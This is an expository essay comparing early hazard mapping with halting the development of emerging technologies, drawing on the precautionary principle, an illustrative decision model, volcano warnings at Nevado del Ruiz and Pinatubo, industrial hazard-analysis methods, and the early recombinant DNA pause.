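# Mapping the hazards of emerging technologies early, or halting their development

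## Hazard maps, halts and the choice between them

People who fear a new technology can press for hazard mapping, which means finding out and recording how the technology could do harm, or for a halt, which is a decision to stop developing it. This choice has come up repeatedly since the 1970s, over recombinant DNA (genetic material that biologists splice together from different organisms), nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules), mirror life (so far hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary cells), and artificial intelligence (AI).

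Mapping a technology's hazards early is a bet that the knowledge will arrive in time to be useful and that somebody will act on it. Those who want a halt are betting that the danger justifies giving up benefits before anyone can prove the danger is real, and that the halt will hold.

### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm. Risk also depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. A drum of solvent is the same hazard in a locked shed as it is beside a welding bench, but the risk is much higher beside the bench.

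The distinction between hazard and risk comes from disaster planning and safety engineering. In its *Definition* of the term, the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) describes a hazard as any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption, and it counts dam failures, factory explosions and chemical spills as technological hazards. According to PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, risk also depends on exposure, meaning the people and property within the hazard's reach, and vulnerability, meaning whatever makes them easier to harm. A volcano on an uninhabited island, for example, is a large hazard but a small risk because nobody lives within its reach.

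Writers on AI have adopted the same vocabulary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) follows the standards body ISO in defining a hazard, such as high voltage or a pathogen, as a property, condition or state that can do harm once something activates it. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "hazard" for potential dangers and "incident" for actual harms.

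In practice, writers disagree about what to call a hazard. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats an AI model's ability to help make biological weapons as the hazard, the release of a pathogen as the event, and the deaths as the consequence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, list the same sort of ability under "hazardous events". Chin concedes that the line between hazards and other sources of risk is partly subjective. The disagreement matters little as long as a writer separates the thing that can do harm from the estimate of how likely it is to do so, because the two need different evidence. A laboratory can sometimes establish a hazard, but estimating a risk requires knowing what people will do with the thing once they have it.

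### What a hazard map contains

A hazard map of a technology is a document that describes what could go wrong, where, how and under what conditions. It may be a register of risks, a published risk report, or a threat model, which is a structured account of how someone could exploit or misuse a system. A full map identifies the source of the harm, the pathway from that source to a victim, the conditions that have to hold along the way, and who or what is exposed. It also lists the early signs of trouble and states how confident its makers are.

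One example is the gene drive, a stretch of DNA that passes to more offspring than ordinary inheritance would allow. Drives occur in nature, and biologists can now build them with the editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, so in principle they could alter, shrink or eliminate a wild population. In *Precaution and governance of emerging technologies* (*Science*, 2016), Kaebnick, Heitman and colleagues imagine a drive that would rid an island of non-native mice to protect the native species. The drive is the source of harm, and the harm could follow three pathways: the mice could interbreed with related species, they could leave the island and carry the drive to places where mice are native, or their loss could disrupt the food web if some island animal has come to depend on them. The exposed parties are those related species, the native mice elsewhere and any island animals that depend on the mice. An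 obvious warning sign, though the article doesn't list any, would be the drive's DNA in a mouse trapped on another shore. Kaebnick and colleagues put confidence low because researchers would still have to study the effects and attach probabilities to them.

A hazard map is useful to anyone who wants to intervene because it shows the pathway from hazard to harm. Chin draws each pathway as a flowchart with the contributing conditions marked, so that a reader can look for a step where a safeguard would prevent the harm. A bare list of dangers doesn't show these steps. Chin also avoids the phrase "threat modelling" for this work because it implies an attacker, and many hazards, such as the one to the mainland mice, have none.

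A hazard map should include an entry for confidence because predictions about technology have often been wrong. *Going Beyond Initial A Priori Analysis* (2014), from the National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering, concludes that forecasts are usually inaccurate and that the errors are major. Planners of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet, expected people to use it mostly to run a distant university's computers. Forecasts fail for several reasons that compound. The underlying science may be unproven, a rival product may be cheaper, budgets and politics shift, and users find purposes that no designer had in mind. The report still recommends a systematic search for problems, because people who have thought through many possible troubles can respond faster to the ones they failed to foresee.

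### From carrying on to a ban

Developers can carry on and deal with harms as they appear. They can also commission a hazard map while they continue, though the map by itself restrains nobody. They can proceed through checkpoints, where work moves to the next stage only if evidence from the last one meets criteria set in advance. Pacing slows development without stopping it. A moratorium stops it for a set time or until a stated condition is met, while a ban has no planned end. Both are halts. When the people able to do the work choose to give it up permanently, this is usually called relinquishment. These categories can overlap in practice. A moratorium is effectively a ban if nobody can meet its condition, and checkpoints don't restrain development if every project passes them.

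The gene drive article defends checkpoints. Members and staff of a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine wrote it after the committee reported on gene drives earlier in 2016. The committee judged that the potential benefits, especially against mosquito-borne diseases, were too great to justify prohibiting research, but that too much was uncertain to commit quickly to using gene drives. It therefore recommended research under four constraints. Anyone who proposes a release must face the questions of value it raises, such as how serious the problem is, what else might solve it, who would bear the harm and who gets to decide. They must also engage the publics concerned. They must test in phases, from the research plan through to monitoring after release, and write criteria in advance, specific to the study, for moving from each phase to the next. Finally,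 they must carry out an ecological risk assessment.

All four requirements concern process. The committee set no figure for, say, how stable a drive must remain over generations. Kaebnick and colleagues expected such demands to emerge case by case, for instance a high level of assurance that a drive would stay within one region. They compared the arrangement to a route with "flashing red lights, checkpoints, and off ramps rather than barricades". They also expected the constraints to stop some releases altogether.

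Checkpoints for halting a project suit technologies that people can test on a small scale and then withdraw, which may not be possible with some gene drives. According to a 2022 review, *Driving down malaria transmission with engineered gene drives*, separate test phases may be impossible after the laboratory stage for drives that sustain themselves and spread without limit. Field testing then becomes a continuum of expanding releases, so the decision to begin depends almost entirely on what researchers learn indoors.

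Hazard maps also need a regulator who can decide whether work goes ahead. According to *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive*, developers planning a first field trial against malaria in Africa would have to apply to national regulators with a protocol already worked out with affected communities and funders. Campaign groups, some scientists and the European Parliament have instead called for a moratorium on gene drive research, including field tests, or for strict application of the precautionary principle to it, as the European Food Safety Authority records in its report on modified insects, *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines for the molecular characterisation*.

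### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The best-known weak statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It states that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to delay cost-effective protective measures. This removes one excuse for inaction but does not specify what anyone should do.

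Around 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, it calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the causal links are not fully established, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. It drops the requirement that the damage be serious or irreversible. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes four versions of increasing strength, taken from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. Under the weakest, uncertainty does not preclude regulation. The second requires a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found harm, and the third requires the use of the best available technology. The strongest, which goes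 further than the Wingspread version, prohibits any activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its advocates can show that it presents no appreciable risk.

Sunstein accepts the weak version as a truism, though a useful one against people who demand certainty before they will spend money. He argues that the strong version gives no guidance. Every option carries risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids regulation, inaction and everything between. Applied to a mosquito gene drive, it would forbid the release, which might damage an ecosystem, and also a ban, which might leave people to die of malaria. He thinks the rule seems to give an answer only because people neglect some of the risks. On his account, they do so because they feel losses more keenly than forgone gains and assume nature is more benign than it is.

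This is a good objection to a principle that any risk can trigger, but few defenders hold such a principle. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry calls it a misconception that a technology's proponents must prove safety with absolute certainty; they have to reach some threshold of proof. Placing the burden on them also gives developers a reason to find out whether a product is safe. If it counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, they may prefer not to look. Kaebnick and colleagues break any precautionary position into a reason to suspect harm, a reason to think the effects uncertain, and a recommended measure. The economist Alan Randall, whose work the encyclopedia entry summarises, expresses the same idea as a schema: if evidence stronger than E shows that an activity raises a threat more serious than T, invoke a remedy more potent than R.

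On this reading, weak and strong versions differ in where they set E, T and R, and most of the dispute is about those settings. Sunstein's suggestion for the weak version fits this pattern. Weak evidence of harm might support more research, somewhat stronger evidence might support public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might support controls. A hazard map would then be the proper response to a suspicion of harm, and a halt would be the proper response to evidence closer to proof. Moving from one response to the next as the evidence grows is sensible, provided there is time to do so.

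### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers may often have to choose between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench useless or harmful measures, while waiting may leave society unprotected. The problem is acute for general-purpose AI, whose capabilities change faster than researchers can gather evidence about its effects. It resembles the older Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change before its effects are known and hard to change afterwards.

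The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes two kinds of arrangement that might ease the dilemma. In one, new evidence of a risk triggers a specific safeguard. In the other, developers must produce evidence of safety before they release a new model. Both are checkpoints, and the second also puts the burden of proof on developers, as the Wingspread group wanted.

Neither mapping hazards nor halting development does much to improve the quality of early evidence. de Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, argues that a technology becomes ready for detailed assessment of its consequences only as it matures. Before that, she thinks, critics do better to examine the promises and visions surrounding it, because detailed forecasts rest on too many assumptions and may draw attention away from more pressing problems. If she is right, hazard maps are least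 reliable when a halt would be least disruptive. She allows that even an improbable scenario can deserve serious attention if its potential impact is vast, and advocates of early halts usually believe they are in that situation.

People who act on incomplete evidence will sometimes restrict something harmless (a false alarm) or let something harmful through (a miss). In ordinary science, researchers guard mainly against asserting links that do not exist, which is a kind of false alarm. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry reports a common view that regulators should instead accept more false alarms to have fewer misses. How many more they should accept depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake and on whether anybody can stop the technology after a true alarm.

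### An illustration with invented numbers

A small model shows how these quantities interact. It is an illustration only, and every number in it is invented.

Suppose a technology is harmful with chance p = 0.1. If it is safe it is worth B = 100, in whatever units one likes, and if it is harmful it costs L = 1,500. The expected value of carrying on is

(1 − p)B − pL = 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,500 = −60.

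A halt that is certain to work scores 0, since it brings neither the benefit nor the harm. So if these were the only options, the halt would score higher, as it would for any p above 0.0625.

Now add mapping. A map costs c = 2. It catches a real hazard with chance s = 0.8 and gives a false alarm about a safe technology with chance f = 0.1. An alarm still has to persuade or compel people to stop, and it leads to a successful halt with chance h. A safe technology therefore delivers its benefit unless a false alarm stops it, which leaves a chance of 1 − fh. A harmful one does its damage unless the map catches it and the halt succeeds, which leaves 1 − sh. The value of mapping is

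−c + (1 − p)B(1 − fh) − pL(1 − sh),

and with the numbers put in, this reduces to −62 + 111h.

| Strategy | Chance that a halt succeeds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | no halt attempted | −60 |
| Halt at once | 1 | 0 |
| Halt at once | 0.5 | −30 |
| Map, halt on alarm | 0.9 | 37.9 |
| Map, halt on alarm | about 0.56 | 0 |
| Map, halt on alarm | 0.3 | −28.7 |
| Map, halt on alarm | 0 | −62 |

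When the power to stop later is strong (h = 0.9), mapping beats even the perfect early halt, because it usually lets a safe technology through. At h = 0.3, the same map scores −28.7, and even a flawless map (s = 1, f = 0) would score −17. If nobody can stop at all, the map leaves everyone worse off than carrying on without it, by exactly the cost of making it.

Weak power to stop development hurts both strategies, so a low h does not always favor the halt. The 0 in the table is the score for a halt that is certain to work. If an early halt holds only half the time, and development otherwise carries on as before, it scores half of −60, or −30, which is practically the same as the poorly heeded map. Comparing a map that everyone ignores with a halt that everyone obeys, or the reverse, assumes the answer.

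The choice depends on how the power to stop changes over time. If an early halt has a chance q of holding, its score is −60(1 − q), and mapping scores better whenever h is greater than roughly 0.02 + 0.54q. If stopping were as easy late as early (h = q), mapping would score better at almost any level. Halting at once is the better choice only if h falls to little more than half of q. The main reason to expect a fall is technological momentum, the growing resistance of a technology to change as money, skills and users gather around it. Whether the fall is that steep is a historical question that a formula can't settle.

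One could also try for the early halt and map only if it fails. With q = 0.5 and h = 0.3, this scores about −14, better than either strategy alone. With h = 0.9, it scores about 19, worse than mapping from the start, because half the time it halts a technology that was probably safe. In the model, trying the halt first beats mapping from the start only when mapping alone scores below zero, which happens when h is under about 0.56.

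### What the model leaves out

The chance p appears as a known number, but nobody knows it for a new technology. Some defenders of precaution would therefore not average at all and would use the maximin rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst case. At worst, carrying on and an unreliable halt both end at −1,500 and mapping ends at −1,502, so maximin favours a halt only if the halt is certain to hold. According to the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposes restricting the rule to cases where the probabilities are unknown or very insecure, the decision-makers care little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the feared outcomes are realistic. People who expect a technology to cure diseases will not agree that they care little for the gains.

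The map's accuracy is another weak point. Even with h at 0.9, mapping scores above zero only if s exceeds about 0.52, so the map has to catch over half of the real hazards. Given what the National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering found about forecasts, an s of 0.8 may be too high for an early-stage technology.

The model also omits considerations that favour mapping. It assumes an alarm can lead only to a halt, whereas developers who learn of a hazard can often redesign the product, confine it or add a safeguard, and keep most of the benefit. Nor does the model account for time. A real moratorium may allow time to draw a better map, so the two strategies need not compete. But a halt can have side effects beyond the loss of B if the work moves to less careful developers or people turn to a substitute with its own hazards.

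The value of h also depends on the map. A vivid, well-documented hazard may prompt action from people who would otherwise have done nothing. After a run of false alarms, people may ignore the next warning.

The most awkward objection to mapping is that it may speed up the technology. Studying a danger closely often means building part of the dangerous thing, training people to handle it and publishing what they learn. Publication may attract investors, and in some fields it may instruct people who want to do harm, an example of an information hazard. In *Precaution*, a reply to the gene drive article, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2017) argued for open research, which he thought would improve safety while hastening discovery, and complained that Kaebnick and colleagues had overlooked it. Whether faster progress is welcome depends on how quickly the ability to stop the technology is declining.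 If mapping drew in enough money and talent to cut h from 0.9 to 0.5, its score would drop from 37.9 to −6.5, even though the map would be as accurate as before.

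## Hazard maps for volcanoes and industrial plants, 1960s to 1991

Hazard mapping became routine for volcanoes and for chemical and nuclear plants between the 1960s and the 1980s. Mapping a volcano does not make it more likely to erupt, so the objection that studying a danger may hasten it does not apply to volcanoes. People cannot stop an eruption and can only get out of its way, so volcanoes are a good test of whether hazard maps change what people do. Chemical and nuclear plants are more like new technologies, because engineers design them and can alter or close them.

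To map a volcano's hazards, geologists mostly find and date the deposits that past eruptions left, and assume that the next eruption could reach as far. Dwight Crandell and Donal Mullineaux of the US Geological Survey (USGS) published an assessment of Mount Rainier in 1967 and one of Mount St. Helens in 1978. They thought St. Helens was likely to erupt within a century, possibly before 2000. It erupted in 1980, with a sideways blast that went well beyond anything they had found in the older deposits.

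### Nevado del Ruiz, 1985

In December 1984, climbers began to report earthquakes and gas plumes at Nevado del Ruiz, a glacier-capped volcano in the Colombian Andes. A United Nations scientist inspected it the following March and recommended seismographs, a hazard map and an evacuation plan, according to the National Research Council's *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, part of an American study of the disaster. In August, INGEOMINAS, Colombia's geological institute, asked for money to make the map. It finished the map on 7 October, five weeks before the eruption. Carvajal (1990), in *Present state of studies of volcanic risk in Colombia*, calls it the first of its kind in the country.

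Six geologists drew the *Mapa preliminar de riesgos volcánicos potenciales del Nevado del Ruiz* (Cepeda, James and colleagues, 1985), which mapped the hazards from lava, sideways blasts, flows of hot gas and ash, and lahars, the fast mudflows that form when an eruption melts a volcano's ice. An accompanying report put the chance of catastrophic lahars at 100 percent if Ruiz erupted. The October map and its 10 November revision both showed mud covering all of Armero, a town of about 30,000 people on the path of an 1845 lahar that had killed 1,000.

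INGEOMINAS presented the map to other national agencies in mid-October. On 29 October the emergency committee for Tolima, the region that includes Armero, reviewed it along with probability estimates and a worst case. Local civil defence offices put copies on their walls. Colombian Civil Defense counted the people living along the rivers and spent 5.3 million pesos on radios, ambulance tyres, body bags and other supplies. It also sent volunteers into the towns, but the volunteers had no detailed knowledge of lahars. The public brochure for Tolima advised people to leave the riverbanks if a mudflow came, and also gave tips on clearing ash from roofs and breathing through a wet handkerchief.

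Members of the Colombian Congress complained that all this might frighten the public, but the National Research Council team found no evidence that it had. Armero's own officials never accepted that the danger was as great as the geologists thought.

The National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991) reconstructs the events of 13 November from accounts that conflict in places. Around 3 p.m. a steam explosion threw up a column of ash, which began falling on Armero two hours later. At a meeting already scheduled for 5 p.m., the Tolima committee used the map to identify towns that should prepare to evacuate, including Armero. At about 7.30 p.m. the Red Cross in the regional capital reportedly radioed its Armero office with an order to evacuate. The investigators heard of no systematic attempt to pass the order on to residents. In a documentary that the geoscience magazine *Eos* described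 in 2021, one survivor remembered a fire truck driving through the town at 6 p.m. with instructions for everybody to stay at home.

The main eruption began just after 9 p.m., during a thunderstorm that kept cutting off the electricity. At 9.45 the regional civil defence director tried to radio Armero and couldn't get through. The mud arrived some time after 11. Local officials may have had up to an hour and three quarters to sound an alarm, and many residents could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour. Estimates of the dead in Armero range from 20,000 to 24,000, according to the National Research Council's *Executive Summary* (1991), and the usual figure is about 23,000. Another lahar killed up to 1,800 people near Chinchiná, on the other side of the mountain.

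The map correctly showed where the mud would go, but it failed partly because it could not show when. INGEOMINAS had pointed out that earthquakes like those at Ruiz had accompanied large eruptions only about a quarter of the time. Geologists who climbed to the summit on 12 November saw no clear sign of an imminent explosion. An evacuation in October would quite probably have looked like a false alarm for weeks, and perhaps for good. Voight (1990), in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, argues that the catastrophe was "a calculated risk", because the government was unwilling to evacuate early or risk a false alarm, and the science was too imprecise for a reliable warning at the last minute.

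People also misunderstood the hazard. Armero's mayor reportedly thought mud would move slowly enough to leave plenty of time to act, and others expected ash or an ordinary flood. USGS's *Lessons Learned from the Armero, Colombia Tragedy* (2009) adds that visiting and Colombian scientists often gave officials vague and contradictory information, while the government's attention was on guerrilla fighting in Bogotá. Nobody had settled how the regional committee would get an alarm to sleeping residents. The committee planned to discuss this on 15 November, but the volcano erupted two days earlier.

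The map also came late, ten months after the first signs and seven months after the United Nations scientist recommended it, which left little time to base a plan on it.

### Pinatubo, 1991

Pinatubo, on the Philippine island of Luzon, had not erupted for about 500 years, and many people living nearby did not know it was a volcano. In August 1990 a team from the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) looked into reports of rumbling and ground cracks and told the provincial governor that volcanic activity was not the cause. Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, who issued the warnings about Pinatubo, record this misjudgement and several later ones in *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, an unusually frank account.

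PHIVOLCS returned to the volcano after steam explosions on 2 April 1991 and recommended that people leave villages within 10 km of the summit. About 5,000 Aetas, the mountain's indigenous people, moved into camps. Three USGS scientists arrived on 23 April with seismometers. On 13 May the joint team measured sulphur dioxide from a helicopter, which was a sign that molten rock was involved. Emissions rose tenfold over the next two weeks.

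The team made its hazard map between monitoring work and public meetings, often with an hour or two of fieldwork a day. One member interpreted aerial photographs while others checked outcrops on foot and collected charcoal from old deposits. Radiocarbon dates suggested a large eruption every 500 to 1,000 years. The team had no time to separate the prehistoric eruptions, so it combined them into one worst case and added a buffer of 1 to 2 km. On 23 May it gave officials in Pampanga province photocopies of a hand-drawn map with question marks on it, and gave President Corazon Aquino and the cabinet a cleaner version. Officials in Tarlac and Zambales provinces received theirs within five days. Officials from Angeles City missed their meeting and were briefed about a week later.

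The maps went out with a five-level alert scheme, in place since 13 May. Level 3 meant that an eruption was possible within two weeks if unrest kept increasing, level 4 that one was possible within 24 hours, and level 5 that one was in progress. Military commanders and civil defence officials drew up contingency plans loosely tied to the levels, so they knew which preparations to begin when the level changed. The team also showed a film of volcanic hazards to audiences ranging from the president to village residents. The volcanologist Maurice Krafft had made it in response to Armero.

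The alert levels and the evacuations then rose together:

| Date in 1991 | Alert level | Recommended radius | Movement of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | 3 | 10 km | about 10,000 Aetas move to camps |
| 9 June | 5 | 20 km | about 25,000 evacuated so far |
| 10 June | 5 | 20 km | 14,500 more leave Clark Air Base, a US base |
| 14 June | 5 | 30 km | 45,000 to 50,000 in camps, besides those from Clark |
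| 15 June | 5 | 40 km | climactic eruption |

Punongbayan and colleagues put the deaths in the eruption at 200 to 300 and estimate that more than 20,000 of those who fled would certainly have died had they stayed. USGS's *Remembering Mount Pinatubo 25 Years Ago* gives a lower estimate of more than 5,000 lives saved, along with $250 million in property. The property savings alone came to many times the cost of the forecasts and evacuations, according to USGS's *Benefits of Volcano Monitoring Far Outweigh Costs* (1997).

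The map was nearly right about the hot flows of gas and ash, which would have killed the most people, and right about most of the mudflows. It also showed ash fall, but the scientists treated ash as a nuisance. A typhoon soaked the ash as it landed, and about 180 people died when roofs collapsed. The cleaner version of the map had made matters worse by showing ash only in the usual wind directions, so ash fell on people elsewhere who had no reason to expect it.

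Officials drew the evacuation zones as circles instead of following the map. A civil defence director thought that circles, drawn with a pencil on a string, were easiest to understand and enforce, and they could be widened as the eruption grew. Some people left homes where they would have done better to stay and clean the roof, and places with greater need ran short of vehicles. The map was most useful for persuading officials that they had a problem. Commanders at Clark could see on a wall-sized copy that their base stood at the edge of the danger zone.

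Even so, the warnings reached people unevenly. For *People's Response to Eruption Warning*, Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues surveyed 234 survivors from the danger zones. Some 71 percent had known of the danger before the large explosions began on 12 June, and 86 percent received an evacuation order, though nearly a third of these received it two or more days late. Some people delayed because of the harvest or because they lacked transport, and some trusted their god, Apo Namalyari, to protect them. All but five eventually left. Warnings were passed on best in villages where an Aeta organisation was active, and an information drive featuring the Krafft film had also reached these villages.

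Better management explains some of the difference in outcomes. The Pinatubo team had an alert scheme that others could plan around, a film that corrected people's idea of the hazard, and a willingness to overstate the danger. It raised the alert to level 5 on 9 June because observers wrongly thought they had seen a deadly hot flow, and the scientists later judged that the mistake had helped persuade more people to flee. But the team was also lucky. *FIRE and MUD*, the collected scientific account of the eruption, describes a "surprisingly orderly and rapid progression" of unrest, with the clearest signs concentrated in about ten days. Armero had only hours to respond, at night and in a storm. The communications drill planned at Pinatubo for 8 June never took place because events overtook it, so the Philippine warning system was as untested as the Colombian one.

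Ruiz erupted again in 1989. By then Colombia had set up permanent monitoring, and scientists had issued daily updates and called for evacuations. Eos reports that nobody died. This only partly supports the case for better warnings, because the most exposed town was no longer there.

Maps and alerts also have drawbacks. In 1992, dome growth at Pinatubo kept the alert at level 5 for months while residents could see nothing happening, and the scientists thought they had probably lost some of the credibility they had earned the year before. Near Colombia's Galeras volcano, an indigenous leader told Eos that the official risk zone had ended construction and investment in his community and left its land almost worthless. Forty years after Armero, *Lessons from 40 years of communicating volcanic risk during crises* (Mani, Barclay and colleagues, 2025) still finds considerable challenges in communicating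 such warnings.

### Three methods from industry

Engineers who find a hazard in a plant's drawings can often remove it before the plant is built. Three methods for finding such hazards became standard, and one invented example can illustrate them all. A chemical reactor gives off heat and needs a steady flow of cooling water. Pump A supplies the water, an identical pump B is on standby, and an automatic system is designed to stop the reaction if the temperature rises too far.

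Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with individual components and works up to the whole system. The US military issued a procedure for it in 1949, and NASA later used it in the Apollo programme. An analyst lists every way each component can fail. A pump, for example, might stop, run slowly or leak. For each failure, the analyst records the likely cause, the effects on nearby equipment and the whole plant, and how an operator would notice. Many firms then score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to set priorities. This method is crude because very different failures can get the same result. A stopped pump scoring 9, 4 and 3 comes to 108, as does a dripping seal scoring 3, 6 and 6, although only the stopped pump could help destroy the reactor. FMEA also considers failures one at a time, so it can miss a disaster that requires two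 of them.

Engineers at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. A small team of designers and operators works through a detailed drawing of the plant pipe by pipe. For each stretch, they state what is supposed to happen, for example that water flows from the tank to the reactor at ten litres a second. They then apply a list of guide words: no, more, less, reverse, as well as, part of, other than. "No flow" leads them to consider a stopped pump. "Reverse flow" might lead them to something nobody had considered, such as chemicals pushing back into the water supply when pressure in the pipe drops. For each plausible deviation, the team writes down causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and assigns someone to add any safeguards that are missing. The work is slow and fairly tedious, and it depends on including people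 who know how operators actually run a plant.

Fault trees run in the opposite direction from FMEA. The analyst picks one disaster and asks what could cause it, then what could cause each of those events, until the branches end in failures with known rates. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient. Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the method around 1961 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, and the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 made it central to nuclear safety.

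In the example, the disaster is a runaway reaction. It requires a loss of cooling AND a failure of the automatic shutdown. Cooling is lost if both pumps fail OR the water main fails. Suppose that in a given year each pump has a 0.01 chance of being out of action when needed, the shutdown system also has 0.01, and the water main has 0.0001. If the failures are independent,

chance that both pumps fail = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

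chance of losing cooling ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0002

chance of a runaway ≈ 0.0002 × 0.01 = 0.000002,

or two in a million.

Now suppose that both pumps stand in a basement with a 0.001 chance of flooding each year. The chance of losing both pumps rises to about 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011, because a single flood would disable both. The chance of losing cooling becomes 0.0012, and the chance of a runaway becomes 12 in a million.

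| Arrangement | Chance of a runaway, per million years of operation |
|---|---|
| All failures independent | 2 |
| A flood disables both pumps | 12 |
| The same, with each pump half as likely to fail on its own | about 11 |
| A flood reaches only pump A | about 2 |
| A flood disables both pumps and the shutdown system | about 1,000 |

When the pumps share a basement, moving one upstairs solves most of the problem, while buying better pumps barely helps. If the shutdown system is in the basement too, the plant is 500 times as dangerous as originally calculated, even though each component is as reliable as before. Analysts who lack data on particular shared causes often assume that some fraction of a component's failures, called the beta factor, will also take out its twin. Here it would be about 9 percent. The beta factor accounts for causes the analysts have forgotten only if they set it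 high enough.

These methods worked partly because somebody had to respond to the results, whereas Armero's officials had a map but no duty to respond to it. A 1992 US regulation, which followed the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, lists all three methods among the acceptable ways to analyse a hazardous process. It requires employers to resolve the findings promptly and document what they did.

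### Earthquake maps after Tohoku

A real case similar to the basement flood occurred on 11 March 2011, when the tsunami from a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Tohoku, in north-eastern Japan, reached the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and disabled 12 of its 13 emergency generators. The plant's defences were designed for a much lower wave. Japan's official forecasters had divided the offshore fault into segments and expected them to break separately or in small groups, causing earthquakes of roughly magnitude 8. Instead, several broke together and released around 30 times the energy of a magnitude 8 earthquake.

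The seismologist Robert Geller argued in *Nature* a few weeks later that Japan should discard its national hazard map and the methods behind it. He noted that every earthquake that had killed ten or more people in Japan since 1979 had struck where the map showed a relatively low probability. Seth Stein, Geller and Mian Liu extended the criticism in 2012 in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*. They argued that large earthquakes recur over centuries or longer, so the available record is usually too short to show the pattern, and mapmakers fill the gap with their preconceptions. They wanted mapmakers to state the uncertainty in their maps and test them against simple alternatives, such as a map that gives a whole region the same hazard.

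Thomas Hanks, Gregory Beroza and Shinji Toda defended the method the same year. A probabilistic map gives the chance of strong shaking at each place, so a damaging earthquake in a low-hazard area does not refute it. The error was in the mapmakers' assumptions about Tohoku, above all the size of earthquake they thought the trench could produce. Mapmakers can correct those assumptions with new evidence and keep the method.

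The defence is logically correct, but it makes the maps hard to check. A common type shows the level of shaking that a site has a 10 percent chance of exceeding in 50 years, or about once in 475 years. If the map is accurate, roughly one site in ten should exceed its level in 50 years. But a single large earthquake shakes hundreds of sites at once, so the results at those sites are not independent. It could take centuries to learn whether the map was accurate, and people have to decide on building codes and sea walls long before then. The defence therefore does not answer the critics' demand for honest error bars, whatever one thinks of the method.

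### What these methods take for granted

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) requires a parts list, and a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) requires a drawing and a clear statement of what the plant should do. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical works at Flixborough in England killed 28 people after staff had bypassed a damaged reactor with a temporary pipe. The only drawing of the pipe was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor. A HAZOP of the original plant could not have identified the hazards of a pipe that did not yet exist. A technology that changes every few months constantly poses a similar problem, because a study of one version can't examine parts that are added later.

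Fault trees also need failure rates, which come from long experience with similar pumps and valves. Without data on past failures, estimates of these rates are weak. If a new device has run n independent trials without failing, one can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A hundred trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 3 percent, and it takes about three million to show that the rate is below one in a million. The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which people will use the device.

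Volcanologists at Pinatubo had no instrument records of earlier eruptions, but they could find the deposits of old hot ash flows and conclude that the next one might reach as far. Developers of an immature technology have no equivalent evidence for its worst case. They can still ask, as in a HAZOP study, what happens if there is more of something, or less, or the reverse, and some engineers now do this with artificial intelligence. They can list possible harms this way, but they have little basis for estimating the probabilities.

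## The pause on recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1982

Biologists who began splicing DNA in the early 1970s had less evidence to work from than the volcanologists at Pinatubo. The organisms they planned to make had never existed, so nobody had seen one escape or cause a disease. They listed the hazards they could imagine, postponed some of their own experiments, and then wrote rules under which most of the work could resume. The episode has become the standard precedent for people who want scientists to pause other research.

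### Berg's abandoned experiment

In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, began preparing to put genes from SV40 into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in small laboratory animals, and she and Berg hoped to learn how its genes worked. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi 2025), when Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971, her instructor, Robert Pollack, pointed out that *E. coli* lives in the human intestine. He feared that a strain carrying a tumour virus's genes might escape and spread cancer, so he contacted Berg and told him to stop.

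Berg saw no real danger in the work at first, but he kept asking people about it. They included about eighty people who talked over beer until midnight at a summer school in Sicily, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (2025). That winter he suspended the work. His group had already joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, but nobody had put the joined DNA into a living cell.

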